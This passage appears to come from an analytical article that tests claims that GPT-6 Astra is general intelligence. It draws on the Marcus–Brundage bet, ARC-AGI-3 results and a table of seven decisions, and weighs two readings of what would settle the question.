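An ordinary adult could do about three of the ten tasks without special training, and even those depend on years of watching films and reading. Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults, two need expert ability, and four are at the limit of what the best people can do. Passing the test requires eight, so someone who did all the ordinary and expert tasks would still need at least two of the hardest, and probably no one alive could pass.

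A participant in the online discussion suspected that most people would struggle even with the first four tasks, and Forrester, a consultancy, thinks several of the ten describe superintelligence. Both are right that the tasks are difficult, so passing them would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but failing them wouldn't show that a machine was less general than a person.

The bet has a sensible rule on training. Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring for each task, on the grounds that nobody writes an Oscar-level screenplay without ever having seen a film. They suggest a limit per task of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks (roughly 400 hours) of an engineer's time.

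As far as Marcus knew in September, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. That looks doubtful for the last task, since Astra formalised the Navier–Stokes proof within days, although the bet requires success on 20 papers from different fields. The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence on the video-game task, but those games wait for the player to move, and many commercial games don't.

### The claim, decision by decision

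The table applies the seven decisions to GPT-6 Astra.

| Decision | Evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing or learning? | Brockman spoke of computer use and of learning from users. Huang gave no definition. | Either reading | A definition and a threshold from the people making the claim |
| How is learning measured? | Fewer moves than the median human finisher on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Very quick learning of small sets of rules | Learning curves for real work, with computing and cost |
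| Which experience counts? | OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips | No claim to learn from scratch as efficiently as a child | The amount of training data, and any practice on the tasks tested |
| Which people? | About 500 members of the public on the games, and college students in Li and colleagues' study | Comparison with ordinary people on games | Comparison with experienced staff in many occupations |
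| Was instruction matched? | Neither side learned the rules of ARC-AGI-3 in advance. Tools and memory differed between harnesses. | A roughly fair comparison when the model keeps its reasoning | The same lessons and feedback for both sides |
| Were the tasks new? | Private ARC-AGI-3 games, and 19 of 21 games won on DiG-bench weeks after its release | Learning that goes beyond one familiar format | OpenAI's account of its practice games, and unfamiliar tasks from ordinary jobs |
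| Does the learning last? | An improvement of 23.8 points over several rounds of text games, against 10.4 for the average student | Learning that carries over between rounds when the system keeps a record | Months in one job, compared with new employees and with copies that keep no memory |

Tools can greatly affect the comparison in the fifth row. In a separate experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict patrols. The people in the study had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results from this experiment as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

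Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had spent much of the year carefully writing instructions to teach its models how the company likes things done. With Astra, some of these made the results worse, because the model found better approaches without them. That is a sign of progress, but it also affects the last row, because a firm can't assume its system's saved notes will remain useful when it installs a new model, and someone would have to check them again.

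### Two readings, two verdicts

A good part of the claim that Astra has the skills holds up. OpenAI has shown Astra laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city and drafting a tax return, according to Axios. OpenAI chose these demonstrations, but together with the mathematics scores they make it plausible that Astra can do a wider range of skilled computer work than any individual person. That falls short of the standard in OpenAI's charter, which Astra has not been shown to meet. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, and there is no broad comparison between Astra and people across paid work.

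On this reading, Brockman and Huang would have to change their minds if testers found many ordinary computer tasks that people can typically do and Astra can't, even with a fair harness. Walsh has predicted something like this, so he could suggest the first tasks. The critics would have to concede if well-informed employers preferred Astra to people for most jobs. How much data Astra needed to learn those jobs would be irrelevant, because only performance matters under the charter.

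The evidence that Astra can learn as people do is strong for periods of a few hours and thin beyond that. Forrester declared Astra a "competent" AGI under criteria it had published in August 2025. Fixing the criteria in advance was good practice, but their first stage requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is a strange standard for general intelligence. Forrester also says that Astra's learning "dies with the run". That is true of a system that discards its notes, but Astra's progress over several rounds of text games shows that the learning need not be lost.

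On this reading, the disagreement is mostly about whether written notes are enough. Brockman told Stratechery that a scratchpad works far better than anyone had reason to expect. He would have to reconsider if Astra's work stopped improving after a few weeks in a job while new employees with the same mentor kept getting better. Critics who say models can't learn on the job would have to reconsider if Astra kept pace with the employees for six months and then applied what it had learned to a second job. Neither result would change Bach's mind, because he objects to the amount of text a model needs before its first day. He and an employer would have to agree on when to start counting a model's practice and instruction.

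Results from newer models have strengthened some rows of the table and left others unchanged. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had both beaten the first Astra on the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness. This suggests that the best models in general, not just one company's, can learn unfamiliar games quickly. An employer can't infer from higher scores on the same games how either model would do after six months of settling claims.
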